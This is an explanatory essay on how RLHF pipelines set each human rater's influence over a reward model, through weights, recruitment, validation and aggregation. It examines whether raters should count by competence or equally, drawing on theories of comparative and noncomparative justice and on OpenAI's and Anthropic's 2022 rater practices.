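# Whether human raters' feedback should be weighted by competence or included as of right

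## How raters' judgments shape a model and where their influence is set

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. These people are called raters, though much of the literature calls them annotators or labellers. Companies that build chatbots use RLHF for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as a kind tone or a clear explanation. Raters often disagree about these qualities, so a developer has to decide whose judgments to use in training and how much each one counts. One view is that raters who judge better should count for more. Another is that everyone has a claim to a say, whatever their skill. A third is that a person's influence should depend on what they stand to gain or lose.

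### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, and then on examples of requests with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. They then sample two of its answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. The standard recipe around the launch of ChatGPT used roughly 100,000 such comparisons, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised February 2026).

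Raters cannot judge every answer that the language model will produce during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers with choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

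Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. For a single comparison the training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this as the most common objective for reward models. It also warns that the labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

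In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward only approximates what people want and optimising too hard against it makes answers worse. In the basic version, raters take no part in this step and influence it only through the reward model's scores.

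Training on human preferences is now one stage among several. Lambert divides current practice into training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, large-scale training on checkable problems comes first, and preference-based reward models are used only at the end. Human preference judgments thus tend to matter most where no answer key exists. This is a problem for weighting raters by competence (the probability that a rater judges correctly where a correct answer exists), because competence is easiest to measure on the questions where developers need raters least.

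### A weight for each rater

Suppose rater i makes nᵢ comparisons, and give that rater a weight wᵢ, a number that multiplies each of the rater's judgments in the loss:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ −log σ(r(chosenᵢⱼ) − r(rejectedᵢⱼ))

The inner sum runs over one person's comparisons and the outer sum over people. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) write the same loss with a separate weight on each comparison, and they set every weight to one in their unweighted baseline. Weighting by rater is the special case in which all of one person's comparisons have the same weight.

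Rater i's share of the total weight is wᵢnᵢ divided by the sum of wₖnₖ over all raters k, where nᵢ is the number of comparisons the rater made and wᵢ is the weight given to each. If every weight is one, this share is the fraction of the comparisons that the rater supplied. For example, if one of ten raters made 500 of 1,000 comparisons, that rater has half the total weight, and the other nine average between 5 and 6% each. These shares follow from leaving the weights out, without anyone having chosen them.

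The effect on the reward model can be just as lopsided. Suppose every comparison pairs a short answer with a long one that is otherwise as good, and the prolific rater always picks the long answer while the other nine always pick the short one. The loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the weighted share of choices, which here is 50%, so the reward model gives short and long answers the same reward even though nine of the ten raters prefer short ones. If the developer instead sets each wᵢ to 1/nᵢ, each rater has a tenth of the total weight. The predicted probability that the short answer is chosen then rises to 90%, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of nine).

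Equal shares make the result noisier, since a slip by someone with few comparisons now moves it further than a slip by the prolific rater. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is about 610, so the 1,000 comparisons carry roughly as much information as 610 equally weighted ones, if the errors are independent. Course slides from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the same tradeoff, in which weighting by volume keeps variance low but reproduces the habits of whoever contributed most. Their running example is an assistant that learns from past reviews of conference papers. The heavy contributors tend to be senior researchers and native English speakers, who need less time to write a review, so volume partly reflects a person's circumstances.

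This changes a real result only if prolific raters judge differently from the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports one of its summary statistics with every pair counting equally and again with every rater counting equally, and the two versions differ by less than one point in each category. That is a descriptive statistic on a small set of cases, and it is weak evidence about commercial training data. In his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls collecting and processing such data the most opaque part of the pipeline.

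Some recipes weight feedback explicitly, but not by rater. InstructGPT, the OpenAI project behind the standard recipe, had raters rank several answers to a prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so OpenAI divided the loss by the number of pairs to stop long rankings from dominating. Lambert explains that this was meant to avoid overfitting to particular prompts. A rater who ranked twice as many prompts still had twice the weight.

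A rater's influence, meaning how far their judgment can change the result, depends on what the reward model already predicts as well as on the rater's weight. The pull of one comparison on the difference in rewards is wᵢ(1 − p), where wᵢ is the weight and p is the probability that the model already gives to the rater's choice. A judgment that the other data predict almost perfectly therefore has very little influence, whatever its weight.

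### Four places where developers set influence

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists four sets of decisions that the designers of a training pipeline have to make: whom to recruit as raters (selection), what to tell them (instructions), whose work to throw away (validation) and how to combine judgments that disagree (aggregation).

Recruitment is the first and bluntest of the four places where raters' influence is set, because anyone outside the pool has a weight of zero. The pools are small compared with the public that uses the models. MultiPref, a research dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), drew on 227 people, with two judgments per comparison from holders of a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Commercial developers mostly buy judgments from data vendors with professional workforces, and some also collect them from their own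 users, as when ChatGPT shows two answers side by side. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts with everyone whom a system will affect and treats the raters as a sample that should approximate the feedback of that whole population. Few developers have recruited raters on that basis.

Instructions leave the weights alone but change what raters are asked to judge. Coyne contrasts asking which answer best fits company policy with asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all. A rater who conscientiously answers the first question may record an opinion they do not hold, and whoever wrote the policy then has most of the influence. Outsiders can seldom check this because, according to Lambert, they normally never see the detailed instructions that buyer and vendor agree on for each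 task. OpenAI's release of the InstructGPT instructions was an early exception.

Developers then discard some of the judgments they collect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, removed 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs of answers or other abnormal behaviour. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same side only 68% of the time. Since the weak preferences were the unstable ones, the researchers kept only the "much better" judgments for testing models. Both cuts are sensible, but the second also removes mild preferences from the test, and these may be most of the preferences some people have.

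Other filters are less obviously justified. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes to infer how attentive each user is from how often they favour the stronger of two models, and to filter the data accordingly. This measure alone can't distinguish a user who sincerely prefers each model half the time from one who clicks at random. Buyers can also discard whole deliveries. Lambert describes vendor contracts of around $500,000 in which the buyer expects to throw out much of the early batches.

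Driss and colleagues weight each training comparison instead of keeping or discarding it. They raise or lower its weight according to how it affects the reward model's performance on a small, trusted target dataset. They tested this on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, with a target dataset of science, mathematics and coding questions. The learned weights cut the loss on unseen questions of that kind by 15% compared with equal weights. This is good evidence that weighting can work technically. The method also lets whoever assembles the target dataset decide whose judgments count, because a comparison gets more weight if it helps the reward model match that dataset.

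The last decision is how to combine judgments that disagree. Suppose three of four raters prefer answer A. A majority vote records A as the winner, and the fourth rater has no influence on that label despite having the same weight as the others. Recording the share instead gives 75%, a lead in reward of about 1.1, so the dissent reduces A's margin. Often there is no vote. *ResponseRank* builds its training set by drawing one of the four MultiPref judgments at random for each comparison, to imitate typical data collection. Any disagreement is then spread over different prompts and combined only in the loss. Conitzer and colleagues call training on such pooled data an opaque or flawed form of preference aggregation, and its effect on minorities is a separate question.

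### Methods that move the question elsewhere

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Developers replace r(A) in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π(A) / π₀(A)), where π(A) is the probability that the language model in training gives answer A, π₀(A) is the same probability for a fixed reference model, usually the one training starts from, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The comparisons are the same as before, so the prolific rater in the example still has half the weight. According to the Stanford slides, people whose writing shaped the reference model also influence the result through it, again in proportion to how much they wrote.

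AI feedback goes further by having a language model compare the answers. Its attraction is mostly its price. Lambert puts one human preference judgment at a dollar or more and one from a leading model at under a cent. He describes human data as noisy with little bias and synthetic data as the reverse, and reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of the method, people write a list of principles, and a language model judges which of two answers better fits a principle drawn from the list. Human raters no longer take part in that step, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that somebody must still decide who has input on the list. Numerical weights can also return, attached to considerations instead of people. In one rubric method that Lambert reproduces, a language model drafts criteria for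 grading an answer and gives each positive criterion a weight from 1 to 5.

Collective alignment uses input from a wider public to set an AI system's rules or behaviour, so it directly addresses the problem of who writes the rules. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on input from over 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The company decided how far this input changed the document. Its staff turned some of the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

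In a related study, OpenAI asked participants to rate six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and let them add their own. Participants couldn't see each other's additions, so each added criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it. Whoever merges these ratings must decide how to compare one person's 10 with a middling average from many people, and whether someone who gives extreme ratings should have more influence than someone who stays near the middle of the scale.

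A developer can therefore choose which document or dataset carries people's influence, but under each of these methods some people have more influence than others, and many have none. The developer must decide which people get a weight above zero in the loss and how large those weights are relative to one another. The developer also needs a reason for the choice, which might be a person's skill at judging, a claim that everyone has regardless of skill, or the size of that person's stake in the outcome.

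## Comparative and noncomparative standards of justice, applied to raters

Suppose a developer ignores one rater altogether and gives another half the weight of an equally good colleague. Both might call this unfair. The ignored rater can complain without mentioning anyone else, while the other rater's complaint depends on a comparison with the colleague. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law and politics, drew the distinction behind these complaints in "Noncomparative Justice", an article in the *Philosophical Review* in 1974.

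### Feinberg's distinction

A comparative standard of justice bases what a person is due on what others are due or receive, while a noncomparative standard bases it only on that person's own rights or deserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* explains the difference with a pie. John's fair share depends on how many other people have a claim to the pie and on the rule for sharing it. But if someone has already promised John the whole pie, the promise alone settles what he is due.

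Wang and Liu (2019) report in *比较性还是内在性*, a Chinese-language article on the debate Feinberg started, that he treated dividing limited goods and applying general rules as comparative matters. His noncomparative examples included unfair punishments and rewards, because these depend on how each person measures up to an objective standard. A court that jails an innocent man does him an injustice even if it jails every other innocent defendant too. But Hurka reports in *Desert* that Feinberg considered a low wage unfair only in comparison with what other workers or the employer earn. A penal system, by contrast, can keep its sentences in proportion to one another and still be unjust because they are all too harsh, as they would be if it executed car thieves.

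A case can involve several people and something to share without being comparative. Thomas (2012), in *Giving Each Person Her Due*, argues this from a puzzle by John Taurek, in which a rescuer can save either one person or a group of five. Taurek would toss a coin, so that all six have an equal chance. Thomas objects that this treats chances of rescue as a good to distribute fairly, when each person simply has a claim to be rescued. He thinks comparative justice needs a real good to distribute and a class of people defined by some criterion, such as citizenship. People who happen to be stranded on the same island are only a collection. Where both the good and the class exist, it is a mistake to ignore the other claimants. Thomas gives the example of an official who decides each welfare claim only on its own merits and bankrupts the programme after the first thousand payments.

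The two standards can conflict. Suppose five researchers deserve an academic honour equally, but there are only three to give. Awarding all three treats two people worse than their equals, while awarding none treats all five alike but gives them all less than they deserve. The encyclopedia describes a case of this kind and accepts both standards as genuine without ranking them. Thomas quotes Feinberg, who says that facts about other people may lead us to withhold what someone is due, but "no new data can upset our judgement about what is his due". A person therefore still has a claim even when we decide not to meet it. Thomas adds that failing to meet a claim is not always wrong, although it leaves something to regret. Developers are often in this position because they can't hear everyone who might have a claim.

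### Whether desert is individual, comparative or both

Much of the later debate is about desert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a desert claim has three parts: a person, what they deserve, and the fact that makes them deserve it. For example, a student deserves a high grade because her work was excellent. Entitlement looks similar but depends on an institution's rules. A customer with a written guarantee is entitled to a refund for faulty goods, whatever his merits.

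The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that desert is both individual and comparative. Weber, in *Should Desert Replace Equality?*, explains Kagan's view with a graph shaped like a mountain. The horizontal axis shows how well off a person is, and the vertical axis shows how good that is in terms of desert. The peak marks what the person deserves absolutely, and having either more or less is worse. Comparative desert separately gives a person a claim when they are worse off than someone equally deserving. Kagan also describes specific desert, which determines who should receive a single fixed benefit. It can favour the less deserving of two people if that person is further below their own peak.

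Richard Arneson denies that there are any peaks. He imagines a world where everyone has exactly what they deserve, until the discovery of huge oilfields triples everyone's well-being. If Kagan were right, everyone would now have far more than they deserve, and the windfall would be bad in at least one respect. Arneson finds this implausible and concludes that all desert is comparative.

Weber replies that the peaks can move. What a child deserves for taking out the rubbish may depend on what the family can afford, without depending on what the neighbours' children get. One could object that peaks which rise with everyone's fortunes are unnecessary, since proportions already explain why the windfall is fair. Weber answers with a different oil example, in which a country triples its citizens' well-being by seizing another country's oilfields. The proportions among its citizens stay the same,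 yet they have more than they deserve. He concedes that a comparison with the robbed country would also show the wrong, but he thinks we can see it without one.

Hurka thinks the answer depends on what people are supposed to deserve. For punishment, and for happiness as a reward for virtue, he accepts both kinds of principle, because each has a gap that the other fills. A purely comparative principle doesn't apply to a person considered alone. It also implies that two equally virtuous people having one unit of pleasure each is no worse than the same two having a thousand each. Under a purely individual principle, "levelling down", which means making the better-off person worse off to match the other, is only a loss. Hurka thinks it removes a real evil of disproportion, even when it is a mistake overall. Some philosophers reject this outright, and the disagreement is about whether a pattern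 can matter when nobody gains from it.

Hurka thinks desert of income is purely comparative. He imagines a rich economy and a poor one that both pay people in proportion to their contribution and effort and have equally happy populations. He sees no difference in desert between them. He is arguing against Samuel Scheffler, who holds that desert depends only on facts about the individual and so can't be a basic principle for distributing economic goods, where each share depends on the others. If Scheffler is right about desert, the same reasoning would rule out deserving a share of influence over a model.

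### Weights, shares and a hearing

None of these philosophers was writing about raters, and applying their distinction to raters goes beyond anything they claimed.

Counting raters equally is a comparative standard, because whether a weight of 1 meets it depends on the other raters' weights. A rater's claim to be heard at all is noncomparative if it rests on something about that person, such as having to live with what the model does. Whether a developer has met that claim depends only on what the developer did with that person's judgment.

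Competence weighting can be either. Suppose a developer sets each rater's weight equal to the fraction of test questions that the rater answers correctly. (This rule is only an illustration, as the weights that make a group's verdict most accurate follow a different formula.) If all raters judge the same number of comparisons, then

wᵢ = cᵢ and sᵢ = wᵢ / Σₖ wₖ

where cᵢ is rater i's competence and sᵢ is the rater's share of the total weight. A rater who gets 80% right has a weight of 0.8, whoever the colleagues are. With nine colleagues who get 60% right, this rater's share is about 13%. If the developer replaces the nine with people who get 90% right, the share falls to 9%, although the rater is exactly as good as before.

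The reward model depends on each rater's share of the total weight. If a developer doubles every weight, the loss doubles but its minimum stays in the same place, so training gives the same result, unless the loss contains another term that doesn't double, such as a penalty on large rewards. A right to a weight of 0.8 therefore guarantees very little influence by itself. The developer could respect it and still give each of the nine colleagues a weight of 80, which would leave the rater about 0.1% of the total. Hurka holds that only proportions matter for income too, but he has to rely on intuition for that claim, whereas the claim about weights follows from the arithmetic.

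Unlike raters' weights, a hearing can't be cut by the same proportion for everyone without loss. *Distributive Justice*, an overview of what philosophers mean by justice, distinguishes comparative fairness, where everyone gets the same proportion of what they are due, from full fairness, where everyone gets all of it. If a developer cuts every weight to a tenth, comparative fairness is intact and the trained model doesn't change. If the developer instead reads only a tenth of what each person submitted, comparative fairness is also intact, but nine tenths of the feedback goes unread.

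The facts that determine a rater's weight can also be comparative. According to the encyclopedia's entry on justice, both the basis of a desert claim and the treatment deserved can be comparative or noncomparative. For raters, the basis might be accuracy against an answer key, which depends on the rater alone, or rank among colleagues. The treatment might be a fixed weight or a multiple of what others get. A rule that keeps the most accurate tenth of raters and gives each a weight of 1 combines a comparative basis with a fixed treatment. A careful rater can lose all influence under this rule because the developer hired more accurate raters. Scoring raters by their agreement with one another has a similar effect, because each rater's score then depends on who the others are.

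| | Noncomparative form | Comparative form |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Each person has a claim to be heard, whoever else is heard | A developer that hears some people must also hear others who are like them in the relevant respect |
| Equal counting | Each person has a claim to a weight of 1, and equality is a side effect | Each person has a claim to the same share as everyone else |
| Competence weighting | A rater's weight depends on that rater's own accuracy | A rater's share depends on how accurate the rater is compared with others |

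One set of weights can satisfy both a comparative and a noncomparative standard. If every rater has a weight of 1, the developer may be aiming at equality or giving each rater a fixed entitlement, and a reader can tell which from the weights only when something changes.

### Three test cases

If a developer dismisses all its raters and lets its designers alone decide how the model should behave, every rater has a weight of zero, and a comparison among them shows no inequality. But if each rater had a claim to be heard, the developer has failed them all, and none is better off because the others fared as badly. The case is like that of the researchers when the committee awards no honours. A developer that has the resources to hear only some of the people with a claim could even make their treatment more equal by hearing none of them. Hurka's levelling down is least attractive here, because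 equality is the only gain.

Whether the arrangement is equal also depends on who is being compared. A comparison among raters leaves out the designers, who have all the influence. If the comparison covers everyone who will live with the model, it includes the designers, and the arrangement is about as unequal as it could be. Pointing out that all raters have the same weight is therefore not enough to defend the designers' position. A defender has to argue that raters have no claim to be heard, or that something about the designers, such as skill or legal responsibility, justifies overriding that claim.

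Adding people raises a different problem, because it reduces each existing rater's influence even though the developer treats everyone equally and still includes everyone's feedback. Suppose 100 raters have equal weights and the developer adds 1,000 more on the same terms. Each original rater's share falls from 1% to 0.09%. If 60 of the original 100 preferred answer A to answer B, one person switching sides would have moved the difference in reward by about 0.04. If the new raters divide in the same proportion, the same switch moves it by about 0.004.

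Only a rater with a claim to a fixed share has lost something they were owed, and such a claim can't extend to everyone who qualifies. No more than 100 people can have 1% each, so a developer who promised 1% to every qualified person would end up in the same position as Thomas's official. According to the encyclopedia, "sufficiency" principles, which hold that each person should have enough, have the same weakness. Another principle has to supplement them when there isn't enough for everyone.

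Weber's movable peaks would let what each rater is due vary with what is available, but this may not rescue the fixed share. In his example the resources grow while the population stays the same, whereas here the total is always 100% and the number of claimants grows. Weber denies that taking other people's claims into account in this way makes a standard comparative. Still, a due share that shrinks with every new claimant is very hard to distinguish from equal division.

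His story about the seized oilfields is more useful here. Suppose the 1,000 newcomers are the company's own sales staff, picked because most of them would favour answer B. If 60 of the 100 original raters prefer A but only 400 of the newcomers do, support for A falls from 60% to about 42%, and the reward model now scores B higher. Every rater has an equal share, just as they would if the newcomers had been drawn by lottery. The original raters can still object to whom the company let in. Losing the majority does not itself wrong them, since 1,000 randomly chosen people with the same opinions would have changed the result just as much. A comparative standard that begins after recruitment will miss the problem, because equal weights can't settle who should be in the pool.

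Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, each get 80% of the test questions right, and anyone this accurate is due a weight of at least 1. The developer gives Ana a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 2. On a purely noncomparative view, Ana has no complaint. Avraham and Statman describe a parallel position in criminal law, on which an offender who gets the sentence he deserves can protest another offender's lenient sentence, but has no more standing to do so than anyone else, because the leniency did him no injustice.

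There is probably more to Ana's case than this. Her complaint is that the developer applied different rules to two people who are alike in the only respect that was supposed to matter. The encyclopedia treats consistency of this kind as a core part of justice. Her loss of influence is trivial, since in a pool of 100 where everyone except Ben has a weight of 1, Ben's extra weight lowers her share from 1% to 0.99%. But it would be odd to excuse the developer because the effect was small.

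Hurka explains, in discussing sentencing, how such differences can arise without anyone making a mistake. He argues that a given crime has no exactly right prison term, only a vague range, perhaps from one year to two. Judges who stay within the range can still give similar offenders very different sentences, and Hurka takes this as a reason for uniform sentencing rules. Measured competence is vague too. If Ana gets 40 of 50 test questions right, the usual 95% interval for her true accuracy runs from about 69% to 91%. Two project managers could defend different readings of that result. So even someone who thinks a weight should depend only on a rater's own competence has a comparative reason to want one rule for everybody.

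### Whether influence is a good that people can claim

These cases assume that people can have a claim to influence over a model. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, leaves political power out of his theory of how to distribute resources, but he admits that the two are connected. He says that someone who has no part in deciding whether to protect an environment he cherishes from pollution is poorer than someone with an important part in that decision. On this view, influence is valuable because of what it lets a person protect. That reasoning applies to a parent who cares how a school's chatbot talks to children about religion, but much less well to a hired rater comparing two summaries of a stranger's email, who might happily accept less influence for the same pay.

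A share of the total weight meets part of Thomas's test for a distributable good, because one rater's larger share leaves less for the others. Thomas also warns against inventing such goods. If a rescuer's time counted as one, every action would distribute something and the idea would be empty. Shares of weight differ from such invented goods because a developer can set them, and changing them changes the model.

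Never having thought about weights does not excuse a developer. According to the encyclopedia, injustice requires an agent, but negligence is enough and the agent need not have intended the result. The prolific rater with half the total weight got that share by default, and the developer could have changed it.

Even where influence is a good, justice may not be the main consideration. According to the encyclopedia, justice gives way to other values when people's interests converge and the question is how best to pursue a common purpose. Its example is an official deciding how much food to stockpile for an emergency. Checking whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a child's medicine is a close parallel. Nobody has an interest in the wrong dose, so a developer who drops inaccurate raters deprives them of nothing they could reasonably claim. In such a case, the argument for counting raters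 equally and their claim to be heard both look weak.

The argument applies to fewer cases than it might appear to. People can agree on the size of a food store and still have competing claims about which town gets it. Similarly, everyone may want accurate medical answers, but if the developer checks only the English ones, speakers of other languages gain less. It also matters who decides that interests converge, because a company that labels a contested question as technical no longer has to hear anyone about it. The exception is safe only where the people affected would agree that they want the same thing.

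### What developers owe raters and what they owe others

Raters have some claims simply because they work for the developer or its contractor. These include truthful instructions, consistent use of the developer's announced rules, and pay even for work that turns out to be useless. If the contract promises weights based on test scores, an accurate rater is entitled to the corresponding weight. But none of this gives raters a lasting claim to shape the model, so a developer can pay a rater in full and stop using that rater's judgments without owing anything more under the contract.

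Accurate raters also don't clearly deserve extra influence in the way that good students deserve good grades. The encyclopedia's entry on desert considers an innocent person whose punishment would have good consequences. Those consequences don't make the person deserve punishment. Developers usually give accurate raters more weight because it improves the model, which is also a reason based on consequences. If a developer carelessly ignores its best rater, the users who get a worse model may have a stronger complaint than the rater does.

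Most users and other affected people never rate anything. When raters stand in for them, treating raters equally and treating users equally can require different weights. Suppose a linguistic minority makes up 10% of users and 2% of raters, and everyone judges the same number of comparisons. Equal weights give the minority 2% of the total. To raise this to 10%, the developer must give each minority rater about 5.4 times the weight of each rater outside the minority. If raters hold their influence on their own behalf, the others can make Ana's complaint. If they hold it as stand-ins for users, the complaint fails, because the raters differ in a relevant way and the extra weight was never a personal benefit.

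It is less clear that users can make comparative claims against one another. According to the encyclopedia, some theories apply comparative principles only within certain relationships, such as taking part in a cooperative scheme (John Rawls) or living under the same state's coercive laws (Thomas Nagel). Raters on one project are plausibly part of a cooperative scheme. It is more doubtful that customers who can switch to another chatbot have a relationship of either kind. People who must use a chatbot to claim a state benefit have a stronger claim, since the state is treating them all through the same system.

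People outside any such relationship can still have noncomparative claims. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone who has never used it, that person can demand a correction. The demand doesn't depend on how the chatbot describes anyone else, or on whether the person had any say in training it.

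## What a rater's judgment is for

A developer that drops a rater for disagreeing with everyone else may be removing an error or silencing a dissenter. The developer can't tell which from the ratings alone, because that depends on why it collected them. Coyne distinguishes three purposes, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and argues that developers often mix them without noticing.

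### Extension, evidence and authority

One purpose of a rater's judgment is to extend the designers' own views to cases they have no time to judge. For this purpose, a good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a rating they disagree with.

Raters provide evidence when they tell the designers something the designers don't already know. If a pharmacist marks a dose as too high, the designers have a reason to change the model even if the dose looked fine to them, and Coyne thinks it would be irrational to ignore that reason. Raters can also provide evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. Designers need expert raters to check a dose, but they normally need a representative sample to learn a community's opinion. A rater with crude ideas about what is offensive can still provide good evidence of what people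 like them think.

When raters act as an authority, a judgment counts because of who made it. Coyne compares raters in this role to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks they are wrong. Their discretion is limited, because what they judge harmful must still fit a reasonable view of harmfulness. On his account, this authority belongs to the group, not to any single rater, and probably only if the designers have consented to it.

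The same votes mean different things under each purpose. Suppose seven of ten raters call an answer harmful. Under extension, the designers can read the answer themselves and throw out all ten ratings. If the ratings are evidence of a fact, and each rater is independently right 60% of the time, the seven-to-three split raises the probability that the answer is harmful from 50% to about 84%. If the ratings are evidence of opinion, they suggest that about 70% of the community thinks the answer is harmful. Under authority, the seven have won a vote, and the remaining question is whether a majority should decide for everyone.

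| Purpose | Selection | Instructions | Validation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Ask what best fits company policy | Compare ratings with the designers' own answers or with other raters' | Usually a single verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise or experience | Ask what is true, given what the rater knows | Compare raters with one another | Usually a single verdict |
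| Evidence about a community's view | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Ask what most people would think | Don't screen for agreement | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Ask what the system should be able to do | Don't screen for agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

A mismatch can do the most damage during validation. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of RLHF research, names two standard ways to screen raters, by their agreement with other raters and by their agreement with experts. Both assume that raters should converge on one answer. In a community that splits 60 to 40 along the same lines on every question, a member of the minority agrees with a randomly chosen member only 40% of the time. If the developer drops everyone who agrees with the others less than half the time,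 this removes the whole minority, and the remaining raters look unanimous.

Expertise about facts does not always come with a credential. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) argues that people in different social positions notice different things. One of its examples is that primatologists overlooked the part female primates play in social hierarchies until more women entered the field. Coyne similarly concludes that a pool of raters meant to detect harms needs variety more than exact proportions, because one member of a small group may spot what everyone else misses.

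### OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters in 2022

Coyne reads OpenAI's InstructGPT as mainly a case of extension and Anthropic's assistant of the same year as mainly a case of evidence, but the original papers don't fit these categories so neatly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Staff flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also scored candidates' replies to delicate prompts, and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The cutoffs were 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking and six out of seven for the replies, but these were soft, and staff made the final choice subjectively.

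This looks like extension, and Coyne quotes the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But Ouyang and colleagues list the raters' preferences first, then their own, then those of the customers whose prompts they used, and they say they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right source. They also told raters to work out what each prompt's writer wanted, so raters who followed instructions were not simply imitating OpenAI's staff.

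OpenAI also hired a second group of raters without the screening test, to see whether the model suited people who had not helped to train it. These raters agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. Screening did not produce a more unanimous group, but this doesn't show that it failed, because the test selected for agreement with researchers.

Anthropic took a different approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It recruited American workers with a high qualification on MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, conjecturing that people who write well also judge answers well.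 They did not filter raters by agreement with the researchers, which they later measured at only about 63%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Coyne takes this as evidence partly because the researchers hoped for a "wisdom of the crowd". Yet Bai and colleagues also say they let the workers' common sense define what was helpful and harmless. If raters define the standard, their ratings can't be evidence of an independent one. That sounds more like authority, but 20 prolific MTurk workers don't represent any public. Most likely, the researchers wanted to test a training technique, and they say they avoided the question of how a deployed model should behave. The ratings were also weak evidence about facts, since the researchers did not expect much fact-checking and raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

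### Incoherent mixtures

Coyne considers authority and extension flatly incompatible. A developer can't pick people for agreeing with it, overrule them when they stop agreeing, and still treat their decisions as binding. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because raters have to follow two standards at once. They don't conflict when the designer wants the model to track something other than the designer's own views, such as the facts or a community's opinion, because raters who track it well are also doing what the designer wants.

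InstructGPT fits this exception better than Coyne allows. He criticises OpenAI for testing whether candidates could recognise sensitive speech, which he thinks belongs to evidence and clashes with extension. But Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters alert to the preferences of different demographic groups, and they could not legally hire by demographic criteria. The problem with the flagging test is that OpenAI's staff supplied the correct answers, so a candidate had to share the staff's idea of what upsets people.

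Evidence and authority combine more easily. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives to juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. But a developer can't tell from this how to build a pipeline, because picking more knowledgeable jurors would strengthen the first reason and weaken the second.

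Coyne calls it self-defeat when parts of a pipeline work against one another, as when a developer recruits people for their knowledge of community standards and then removes those who disagree with the designers. One of his milder examples is a Slack channel in which, he says, Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters and so diluted their independent judgment. But Bai and colleagues, describing their recruitment, say the channel was for checking that pay was fair and letting workers report problems. The example is weak unless hard cases also came up there. OpenAI did answer raters' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room, but that fits extension well.

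Fragmentation is a form of self-defeat caused by unclear instructions. Some raters guess what the company wants, others report what they believe, and the reward model is trained on a mixture of the two. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The published version of that sentence comes from the instructions for final evaluations, which also define all three words and explain which should usually take priority. Even with these definitions, a careful rater could follow every line and not know whose standard to apply. In one passage, raters must predict which answer is more likely to harm a user, but the guiding principle for borderline cases is which answer they would rather receive, which is a personal preference.

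Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of the process doesn't match how it works. A company might announce that independent experts or the public decided something when its own staff kept control. Coyne worries that if the model later harms someone, people who never had the power to prevent it will seem partly to blame.

### Separate pipelines and the place of specialists

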